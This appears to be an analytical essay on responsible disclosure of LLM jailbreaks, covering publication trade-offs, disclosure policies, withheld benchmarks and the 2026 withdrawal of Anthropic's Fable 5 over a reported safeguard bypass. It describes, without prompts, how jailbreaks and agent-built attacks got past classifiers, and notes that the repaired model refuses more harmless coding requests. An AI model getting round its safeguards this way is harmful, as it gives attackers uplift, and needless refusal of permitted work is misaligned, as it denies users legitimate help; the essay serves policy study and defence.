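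Agents also make secrecy less useful. Two of the agents in the study, running on models from different companies, independently found the same idea. An attacker's agent might also find an idea that a researcher has kept secret. In the earlier worked example, silence stopped being the better choice once attackers were likely enough to find the flaw themselves, and cheap automated searches could make discovery that likely for some jailbreaks. The agents' shared idea is only one case, though, and both agents started from the same library and pursued the same goal. Attackers who start with different material may be less likely to find the same ideas.

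The same study also gives a reason for secrecy. Agents that started with a single published method did much worse than agents with the full library, even though they could search the internet. Much of the library consisted of refinements of one older attack, from which more than 30 methods derive. Many of these refinements probably come from the kind of paper that Rando thinks nobody should write. Even if a minor refinement teaches a human reader almost nothing, an agent may find a use for it by trying it in combination with dozens of others.

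Panfilov and colleagues' comparison makes their own defence of publication less convincing, because it suggests that attackers who rely on agents would find considerably less without published work. They argue that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that silence only helps attackers who would find them anyway. They also expect little serious misuse, partly because their methods require access to a model's inner workings, so an attacker can't apply them directly to a model that a company keeps on its own computers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access.

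Withholding new papers would keep their ideas out of the published literature but would not remove the ideas already there. Publishing the papers without their code would achieve less, since Fang and colleagues found that agents can work from the text alone.

Defenders use the same material. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a common form of automated red-teaming that draws on large public collections of jailbreak tactics. Researchers at the American bank Capital One have proposed a new method that still uses these crowdsourced tactics. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* points out that automated jailbreaking could help developers generate data for training classifiers. Panfilov and colleagues argue that nobody should believe a defence is robust until it has withstood attacks designed by agents. If researchers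 stopped adding to the public collections, these tests would gradually become less demanding, and weak defences would be more likely to pass. Large developers could partly compensate with private collections, but university groups probably could not.

The balance may change as agents improve. Panfilov and colleagues saw few new ideas from their agents, but they treat this as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their set-up made it hard for the agents to explore half-formed ideas. Stronger models than the ones they used are also now available. Agents that can invent new kinds of attack would depend less on published papers, so withholding those papers would delay attackers less. The limits of human ingenuity that Creo and colleagues describe might not apply to such agents.

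## Publishing in part, with notice, delay and withheld detail

A researcher who finds a new jailbreak usually has options between publishing everything and saying nothing. They can decide separately whom to tell first, how long to wait before telling everyone else, and how much to tell them. For example, they could give the developer all the details immediately, publish the success rates two months later, and never release the prompts.

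### Whom to tell first

If a company runs a model on its own computers, it is the obvious one to tell about a weakness, because nobody else can change the safeguards. Telling only that company limits how many people know about the weakness, but it leaves out other developers whose models share it. It also achieves nothing if nobody at the company reads the report.

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues recommend that researchers try to give notice even when a model is open-weight, by writing to its makers or raising the issue on the site that hosts it. The makers can at least warn people who have downloaded the model and improve the next version.

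Sometimes a researcher who finds a flaw has no one to report it to. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would let patients make an informed choice, but keeping it secret would spare them worry. Similar cases in ordinary software led to computer emergency response teams, trusted bodies that can take a report when there is no vendor to handle it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent coordinator to do the same for jailbreaks.

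### How long to wait

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers give notice 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did. In software, this gives the vendor time to write a patch, but a flaw in a model may be part of how the model works, or fixing it may require retraining that costs too much.

Their example is LAION-5B, a public dataset used for training AI. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, its makers took it offline, but this didn't change the models already trained on it. Developers had to choose between retraining those models and accepting the risk. Disclosure still helped, because they couldn't have made that choice without knowing about the problem.

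A deadline also puts pressure on the developer. In the earlier example of the travel assistant, immediate publication frightened the firm into fixing the jailbreak within two months, while a private report with no deadline led to a fix after six. Suppose the researcher instead tells the firm privately and promises to publish in two months. If the firm finishes the fix just in time, the only harm comes from the chance that attackers find the jailbreak in the first month and use it in the second. If the firm does nothing until the jailbreak is public, attackers have two more months to use it.

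| Invented case | Expected harm, 5% monthly chance of discovery | Expected harm, 40% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 2 | 2 |
| Private notice, no deadline, fix after 6 months | 0.70 | 3.62 |
| Two-month deadline, firm meets it | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Two-month deadline, firm ignores it | 2.05 | 2.40 |

In this model, setting a deadline is better than publishing at once even if the firm will probably miss it. A one-in-five chance that the firm meets the deadline is enough at the 40% rate, and a one-in-forty chance is enough at the 5% rate.

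The choice between setting a deadline and waiting indefinitely is closer. If attackers are unlikely to find the jailbreak, a deadline is better only if the firm has at least a two-thirds chance of meeting it. That is a good reason to extend the deadline for a firm visibly working on a fix. If attackers are likely to find the jailbreak soon, a deadline is better even when the firm ignores it, and an extension is much riskier.

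### How much to publish

The least a researcher can publish is a success rate, for example that a named model gave harmful answers to 80 of 100 requests. This lets customers compare products and embarrasses the developer. Attackers learn which product to try, but not how to attack it. But nobody else can check the figure, and jailbreak researchers have an incentive to exaggerate.

Publishing the general idea of an attack lets other developers test their own models and lets academics study the cause. Skilled attackers can also work from it, and *Jailbreak Foundry* demonstrated that AI agents can too. Exact prompts let other people check the result quickly, but anyone can copy them. Code makes it easy to repeat an attack on many models, which helps both busy security teams and unskilled criminals.

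Lent and colleagues give more weight to the security team's needs. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while security teams have other work. They therefore criticize the lack of usable code in 36% of the papers they reviewed. But they also say that researchers who think their code is too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish the paper at all.

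Public pressure on a developer depends mostly on publishing the product's name and the attack's success rate. Withholding the prompts and code therefore reduces that pressure only slightly, but it makes the result much harder to reproduce. Researchers usually compromise by showing the withheld material to a few people they trust. This works only if those people are independent enough to report a mistake.

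Professional AI evaluators face the same choice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises them to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, withholds hazardous material but says whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also does not let developers remove unfavourable findings. Both rules make it harder to hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. AISI reports that the international network of government AI institutes discussed what evaluators should share but did not settle the question.

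### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets rules for these choices in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It designed the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during these evaluations under requirement 5.4 of the standard.

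The policy divides flaws into two categories. A *security vulnerability* is a reproducible flaw that meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category covers traditional software flaws and the "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses that are most severe, such as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with a model's behaviour are *behavioural flaws*, including flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and damage to users' mental health.

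The third condition is a poor fit for universal jailbreaks because it leaves open whether blocking one counts as a specific fix. If it does, universal jailbreaks belong in the first category, where Transluce evidently wants them. If only removing the underlying weakness counts, many fall into the second, for which Transluce promises much less. The policy would be clearer if it treated every universal jailbreak as a security vulnerability, whether or not anyone can fix it.

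Transluce will generally disclose a new security vulnerability to both the developer and the public, usually telling the developer first. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce will generally not delay publication more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless both sides agree to a longer wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. Transluce may also tell companies that host the affected system and other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

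Transluce decides case by case whether to give a developer advance notice of a behavioural flaw. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users into bad decisions. Criminals would gain little from learning this, but customers could switch to a safer product, so delaying publication would mainly prolong the harm.

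The first of the policy's five exceptions is for *information hazards*. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, especially if nobody can patch the system. But Carlini thinks the finder of an unpatchable flaw should publish soon. The two positions are compatible if the finder promptly warns people that the flaw exists and withholds the dangerous details.

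The second exception protects *evaluation integrity*. Transluce may keep some of its attack prompts secret so that it can later test whether a repair works. A developer that has seen every prompt could block only those and leave the wider problem unfixed.

Under the third exception, Transluce may skip advance notice to developers that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers, or that have no reasonable disclosure policy offering *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. This protects the researcher and gives developers a reason to write a decent policy, but it can harm the developer's customers, because attackers may learn of the flaw as soon as the developer does.

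The fourth exception covers *binding agreements*. Transluce sometimes gets privileged access to a system in return for promising confidentiality, which may prevent it from following its own rules. In those cases, it says it will follow the spirit of the rules as far as the agreement allows. This exception could become the largest gap in the policy, because a developer could offer valuable access in exchange for more secrecy than the 60-day rule allows. The last exception, for *privacy*, lets Transluce remove sensitive personal information.

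Almost every promise in the policy includes "generally" or "may", so an outsider would struggle to prove that Transluce had broken one. The policy still commits Transluce to more than a case-by-case approach would, because a developer that receives a report knows roughly when the public will hear about the flaw.

### A benchmark that keeps its attacks secret

A benchmark compares many products, so its publishers have to decide how much to reveal about each. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released one for jailbreaks in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open-weight models and eleven known jailbreak techniques. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of harmful requests made plainly and to 18.65% of the same requests with a jailbreak added.

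Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each model and how much its safety fell under attack. They also published results for each kind of harm and each kind of attack, but only as averages across all eight models. They withheld the specific techniques, the prompts and the code. They described how the automatic grader works and how often it makes mistakes, but kept its components secret.

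Besides fearing misuse, they wanted, like Gray Swan, to keep developers from training on the test, which would be a reason for secrecy even if the jailbreaks were harmless. An earlier benchmark, JailbreakBench, required people who submitted attacks to make their material public. This lets anyone reproduce the results, but it also lets developers train on the prompts.

Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected. They asked how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or mainly lacked materials. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models.

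Maple and colleagues expect to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation in future versions, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. They expect to do so even though the material has no lawful purpose, which might seem to call for the most secrecy. A success rate would help somebody who wants the material only by showing which model to try.

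For now they have published no results for individual models on any particular kind of harm. They decided to release such results only with margins of error, and the current grader makes too many mistakes to give reliable margins. The benchmark also has only 24 basic requests for each kind of harm. Even with a perfect grader, a measured rate of 20% on 24 independent requests would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. This is a sensible reason for delay, since a wrong figure could lead customers to choose the less secure product.

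Outsiders have to trust much of what MLCommons reports, because it shares the full evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The only review Maple and colleagues report so far was by a member organisation, which looked at how they had implemented the attacks. Several of the people who wrote the benchmark work for companies that sell AI products or the chips that run them, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. A review by somebody outside the consortium would be more convincing.

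### Checking whether the missing details matter

Researchers who withhold part of an attack usually have to guess how much this will slow an attacker down. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes an automated attack that got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and its research team tried to find out rather than guess. The team told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing the paper in February 2026. Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI's help and started work on countermeasures. The paper describes the general method but leaves out significant details, the attack text and the code.

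The team then watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that using the paper against a real system would take substantial further research and development. Such a test is much better than guessing, and other researchers could easily adopt it. But the team's impact statement, which describes the test, gives neither the number of engineers nor the time they had, so readers can't tell whether another week of work would have been enough.

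Checking whether human engineers can rebuild an attack from a paper may also no longer be the right test, because the AI agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* could rebuild attacks from text alone. The papers those agents used may not have omitted anything on purpose, so attacks from a paper with deliberate gaps could be harder to rebuild. A team could give its draft to such agents before publication and remove more detail if they succeeded. Even if they failed, a stronger model might fill the gaps a year later.

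The team gives three reasons for publishing at all. No single patch can fix the weakness, so people who rely on similar defences should know about it. The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring it already. The attack also suggests a remedy, looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. The last reason is the most persuasive because it gives defenders something to do. The second could justify publishing almost any clever attack, since it is hard to rule out that attackers are already working on it.

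*ADVERSA*, a 2026 paper, withheld its exact prompts because they might help attackers without adding enough to the science. It also withheld descriptions of two of the harmful tasks, but offered summaries to verified safety researchers. Yet it released its testing framework, while acknowledging that people could use it to probe models for weaknesses. The framework may be more dangerous than the prompts, because attackers can still use it to test new prompts after developers block the old ones.

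He saw no need to tell the developers first because his general approaches were already well known, but that is a poor reason not to write to them at all. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could have learned from the exact prompts where their safeguards had failed, and sending the prompts would have taken him very little effort.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) gave OpenAI the full technical details of their attack, including their prompt templates, and then published the method in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* with the harmful parts of the examples removed. They argue that anyone with ordinary access to a model can carry out the attack, so concealing it offers "limited security benefit".

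This argument is flawed because an attack can be easy to use but hard to discover. Publishing such an attack helps exactly the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could use it but probably wouldn't think of it themselves. Secrecy would offer little benefit only if many attackers were likely to find the method on their own. Telling OpenAI first is a better defence of their decision, but they don't say in their ethics statement how long the company had to respond.

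### What researchers usually do

The teams behind these papers at least explained their decisions, but many researchers don't, according to two reviews. The 2026 revision of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) covers 54 papers about AI agents that break into computer systems. Of these, 37% had a separate ethics section and another 31% commented on ethics elsewhere. While 57% acknowledged that the work was dual use, only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or explaining how to defend against an AI attacker.

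Only two papers (4%) said that better future models would make their system easier to abuse. The omission is serious because anyone can make such an agent more capable by connecting it to a newer model. The researchers took much more care over accidents in their own laboratories, and 91% described precautions such as isolating the agent from other computers or having a person approve its actions.

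Nine of the 54 papers used jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards and make it cooperate. None reported telling the company that provided the model. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see these jailbreaks as an unremarkable by-product of their work. The habit goes back to two of the earliest papers in the field, one of which Happe and Cito wrote. The one team that found new flaws in ordinary software did report them to the vendors.

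Papers that acknowledged dual use were more likely to come with code or attack prompts. Half the papers included such material, and 70% of those acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. Only 7% of all the papers reported withholding or restricting code for security reasons.

In the other review, Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language technology. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them, and no statement in any of the 80 that the researchers had used coordinated disclosure. This is partly because many of the papers studied older, freely available models, for which it is unclear who would make a repair. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention coordinated disclosure either.

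Both reviews are based on what researchers wrote, and some researchers may have told a developer without mentioning it. Happe and Cito therefore describe their findings as gaps in reporting and do not accuse anyone of misconduct. Neither sample represents jailbreak research as a whole, because one covers hacking agents and the other includes many papers that propose defences.

Conferences could change these habits because researchers need to get their papers accepted. Six leading security conferences had ethics rules in 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that broke them. Happe and Cito doubt this will be enough, since authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without doing anything to prevent them. They want conferences to ask how authors will release their code and what defenders should do, and authors to report jailbreaks to model providers as they would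 report other flaws. A conference could start by requiring authors to state whom they told and on what date. This would take one sentence, and the developer could confirm it.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

Even a conscientious researcher may find disclosure impractical. Lent and colleagues point out that the field rewards people for testing more and more models, while each private report requires personal correspondence. Somebody whose jailbreak works on ten companies' models may have to deal with ten addresses, policies and deadlines. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, ETSI EN 304 223 requires AI developers and operators to publish a disclosure policy. That would give researchers somewhere to send their reports, but they would still have to contact each company separately.

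*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for evaluations by outsiders and a coordinated system for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI, according to HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and helped write the paper. Its authors, who include specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, want the system to protect researchers as well as improve security. HackerOne believes that the methods companies already use to manage software flaws could be adapted to AI, though it has a commercial interest in companies doing this.

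Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the organisation Humane Intelligence, made the common complaint about AI testing that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A shared reporting system would give outsiders a regular way to send companies their findings, and could reveal which companies repeatedly ignore them.

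A shared system for reporting jailbreaks would also create new problems. Its collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, so whoever ran it would need very good security. The coordinator would also have to set a single deadline for companies that work at different speeds. If the fastest company changed its safeguards first, attackers might work out the flaw from the change and use it against the others, much as they learn about flaws from software patches. Waiting for the slowest company would leave everybody's customers exposed for longer. The coordinator could reasonably set a deadline that most companies can meet and publish only a general warning when it expires, withholding the prompts while the others catch up.

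### Pliny the Liberator's withheld technique

Researchers may keep an attack secret for political reasons, but all these arrangements assume they do so because criminals might use it. In July 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, famous for posting jailbreaks publicly, claimed to have a universal technique and withheld it, citing the political climate. The US government had recently shut off access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, so anyone who published a new one had reason to expect consequences far beyond the developer fixing the flaw.

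None of Transluce's exceptions fits well with withholding a technique until the political climate improves. The exception for information hazards mainly concerns misuse of the details by malicious people. The exception for uncooperative developers allows Transluce to publish without warning them, which is the opposite of what Pliny did. Under Transluce's ordinary rule, affected developers would learn of the technique first, and the public would generally learn of it within 60 days. A researcher who waits for the political climate to improve has no such deadline.

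Announcing an attack without describing it is also an unhelpful form of partial publication. Attackers learn that a universal technique may exist, which could encourage them to look for it. Developers don't know what to fix unless they get the details privately. Customers can't tell whether the claim is true, and a success rate would not help them much without independent confirmation.

A jailbreaker in this position could give the technique to the developers and to a government institute such as AISI, which could test it and publish only whether it worked. Maple and colleagues mention timestamped submissions as a way to preserve researchers' credit without making an attack public. These would suit a jailbreaker who later wants to prove they found the technique first. These measures would not remove the political risk, because a government may well find a confirmed universal jailbreak more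 alarming than an unproven claim. A private report to the developers alone would carry less of that risk and still let them start on a fix.

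## Stopping deployment instead of research

An alternative to pausing research is to withdraw systems that known attacks make unsafe. A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak can switch the system off until it has a fix, while research continues. Carmakers similarly recall cars with bad brakes without stopping crash tests.

Withdrawing a deployed system protects people immediately, because attackers cannot jailbreak a model that nobody can reach. The company that sells the system also bears the cost, which gives it a reason to test the system properly before launch. Withdrawal does not work for open-weight models, because their makers cannot recall them.

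Stopping deployment also takes the system away from everyone who uses it for good purposes. Suppose that each month attackers do *h* units of harm with a jailbreak they already have, while other people get *b* units of benefit from the system. Only a share *s* of the harm stops when the system goes offline, because some attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Taking the system offline is then worthwhile only if *s* × *h* is greater than *b*.

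For the travel assistant in the earlier example, *s* is 1, because no other system holds its customers' bookings. *s* may be lower for a jailbreak that makes a model help with hacking, because other models may help too. If nine-tenths of the harm would still happen through those models, *s* is 0.1, and withdrawal is justified only if the harm is more than ten times the benefit. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline over a reported jailbreak, and much of the dispute that followed was in effect about the size of *s*.

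### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

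Within days, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 12, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and those on its staff. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back online worldwide on July 1.

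The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, though only for users the government had approved. This suggests checking who uses a model can partly replace safeguards on what it will do. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans.

The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written soon afterwards, notes that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

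### The administration's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order the next day in a social media post quoted in the news agency ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused." The government then issued the order "reluctantly", he wrote, and hoped Fable would return to general release as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem.

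Sacks also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. He argued that the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly say that a jailbreak giving access to it was not serious. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus making a similar point, that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will find that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

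This is a strong case. Anthropic had released the model to the public on the understanding that its safeguards would block its most dangerous skills, so a flaw in the safeguards called the release into question. The company had also just filed confidentially to go public, and with so much money at stake it was a poor judge of how serious the flaw was. And if researchers at an American company could find the flaw in a few days, a hostile government might find it just as quickly. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reportedly reasoned this way.

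The exploit code is probably the best evidence for the administration's side. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published rules for the model under which the classifiers should block exploit development, among other activities, because it has a high potential for harm even though security professionals do it every day.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, calls the jailbreak narrow. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of what it believed to be the technique and found that it uncovered a few minor, known flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

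The company later tested this claim on a range of models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, *s* was close to zero for everything in the Amazon report, and switching off Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers.

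Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks and aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive to find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. The government's standard has the same problem as defining "secure" as "no known attack". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a theoretical reason to take this problem seriously. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible hostile prompt.

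Anthropic did not deny that governments should be able to stop a release, but it wanted them to do so through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, made much the same criticism of the order and asked Congress to create such a process.

### Moussouris's case

Katie Moussouris designed early bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic had privately shown her the research paper behind the order. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

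She went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had got past a safeguard. Fable 5 had refused their first request but then helped them repair faulty code. The researchers took several manual steps to turn its answers into tests of the repairs. She considered this defensive work that security teams do daily, and she thought the requests succeeded because they were defensive. She concluded that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at repairing software.

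Moussouris also argued that export controls would not stop attackers. She expected foreign and open-weight models, which the United States cannot recall, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. She had spent years helping to renegotiate the 2013 export rules on intrusion software, which had unintentionally harmed defenders, and she thought this order did the same.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows that many professionals found the model useful and the order alarming, but it is weak evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. She had read it only because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

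### What is in dispute

People disagree even about what happened. Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, while Anthropic's statement mentions no such request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security, says more cautiously that Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak" or disable access. It also says researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

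The motive is disputed too. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Warner wondered whether hostility to Anthropic explained the new order, and CyberScoop notes that the order left out Daybreak, a comparable OpenAI product. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute. The government may have left out Daybreak because it had no report about it.

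The most important disagreement is about how much the technique could get the model to do. Moussouris writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were publicly known or that they had planted themselves. This is a sensible way to run a test, because the testers know what the model should find. But weaker models would be expected to find such flaws too, which makes Anthropic's comparison less reassuring. The comparison shows that the results in the report were nothing special, but not whether the same technique could have made Fable 5 find flaws that only the strongest models can find.

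Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which leaves open the possibility that it could. Testing the technique on much harder code and comparing Fable 5 with other models could have settled the question. The government has not said that it ran such tests before June 12. The decision to withdraw a model therefore depended on attack research that either had not been done or had been kept secret.

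Moussouris and the administration may also have used different names for the same code. To check that a repair works, a programmer may need a test script that tries to trigger the original flaw, and an attacker can use the same script as the start of an exploit.

### What the repair cost

Anthropic ended the standoff by training another classifier, aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. This describes its limits fairly, because the 99% figure doesn't cover variations on that technique.

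The drawback is that Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for these refusals to compare with the 99%, which matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but apparently right that blocking it would hurt defenders.

The gain in security is doubtful. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. For the work in the Amazon report, the repair may have done little more than change which Claude model answers. The repair would be more valuable if the technique could also have given users access to Fable 5 skills that fewer models have.

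The government's testers do not seem to have thought the original safeguards were weak. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested them before and after the repair and, Anthropic reports, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account of CAISI's view comes only from Anthropic, the company it was testing. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

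The case is a disappointing test of the principle. Withdrawing the model did lead to a repair in less than three weeks, so the pressure worked. But every user lost access for 19 days over a technique that, on the public evidence, gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The withdrawal also interrupted research, because independent researchers could not test Fable 5 while it was offline, although CAISI could. A government that wants independent research to continue during a withdrawal has to arrange access for those researchers.

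### A scale for severity

The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes:

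- *Capability gain* is another name for uplift. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A score of 0 ends the grading, and the jailbreak is at level 0.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
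- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models someone who already has the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It scores full marks if it is public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted person has reported it in confidence.

The grader adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a total of 0 gives level 0 and the highest totals give level 4. One of Anthropic's examples at level 4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. The grader may raise the calculated level, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

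A hypothetical jailbreak shows how publication affects the score. It makes a model find flaws in hotel-booking websites that ordinary scanning software misses, and it scores 2 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 1 for ease of weaponization. The example assumes point values for the three steps of discoverability that Mitchell describes: 0 for techniques that need specialist work or remain confidential, 1 for techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find, and 2 for techniques that are already public.

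| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in confidence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Published | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Published, after ordinary scanners catch up | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Publishing the jailbreak raises the total from 4 to 6, even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed. If the new total crosses a cut-off between levels, the level rises too. A researcher who publishes before the developer fixes the problem could therefore turn a jailbreak that the developer may deal with in its own time into one that might justify withdrawing the model.

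The draft needs to be clearer about simple jailbreaks. A technique gets full marks for discoverability if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A simple jailbreak that someone reports privately fits both descriptions. Full marks would be the safer score, because others could still find the jailbreak on their own.

The last row of the table works like Anthropic's Log4Shell example, in which the score falls to zero once every scanner can find the flaw. In the invented case, the technique is still public and easy to use, but neither affects the score once the capability gain is zero.

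This is the right way to decide whether to withdraw one product, since a low capability gain means a low *s*, but it is a poor guide to public safety. If another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the severity score of a Fable 5 jailbreak falls even though attackers have more help. A government that looked only at the score might conclude that the danger had passed.

### Who does the grading

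On Anthropic's scale, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would apparently be at level 0. If weaker models really could do everything the technique achieved, the capability gain was zero, and no other factor would affect the rating. That rating may be correct, but Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of the dispute, and Fable 5 is one of the products it would be used to rate. Amazon helped draft it, which is some reassurance because Amazon's researchers wrote the report.

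Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors keeping their own severity scores, and would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but point out that developers like to boast of surviving outside tests, and so gain from understating the severity of a jailbreak. The rule that nobody may lower a calculated level helps only a little, because whoever assigns the four scores has already largely determined that level.

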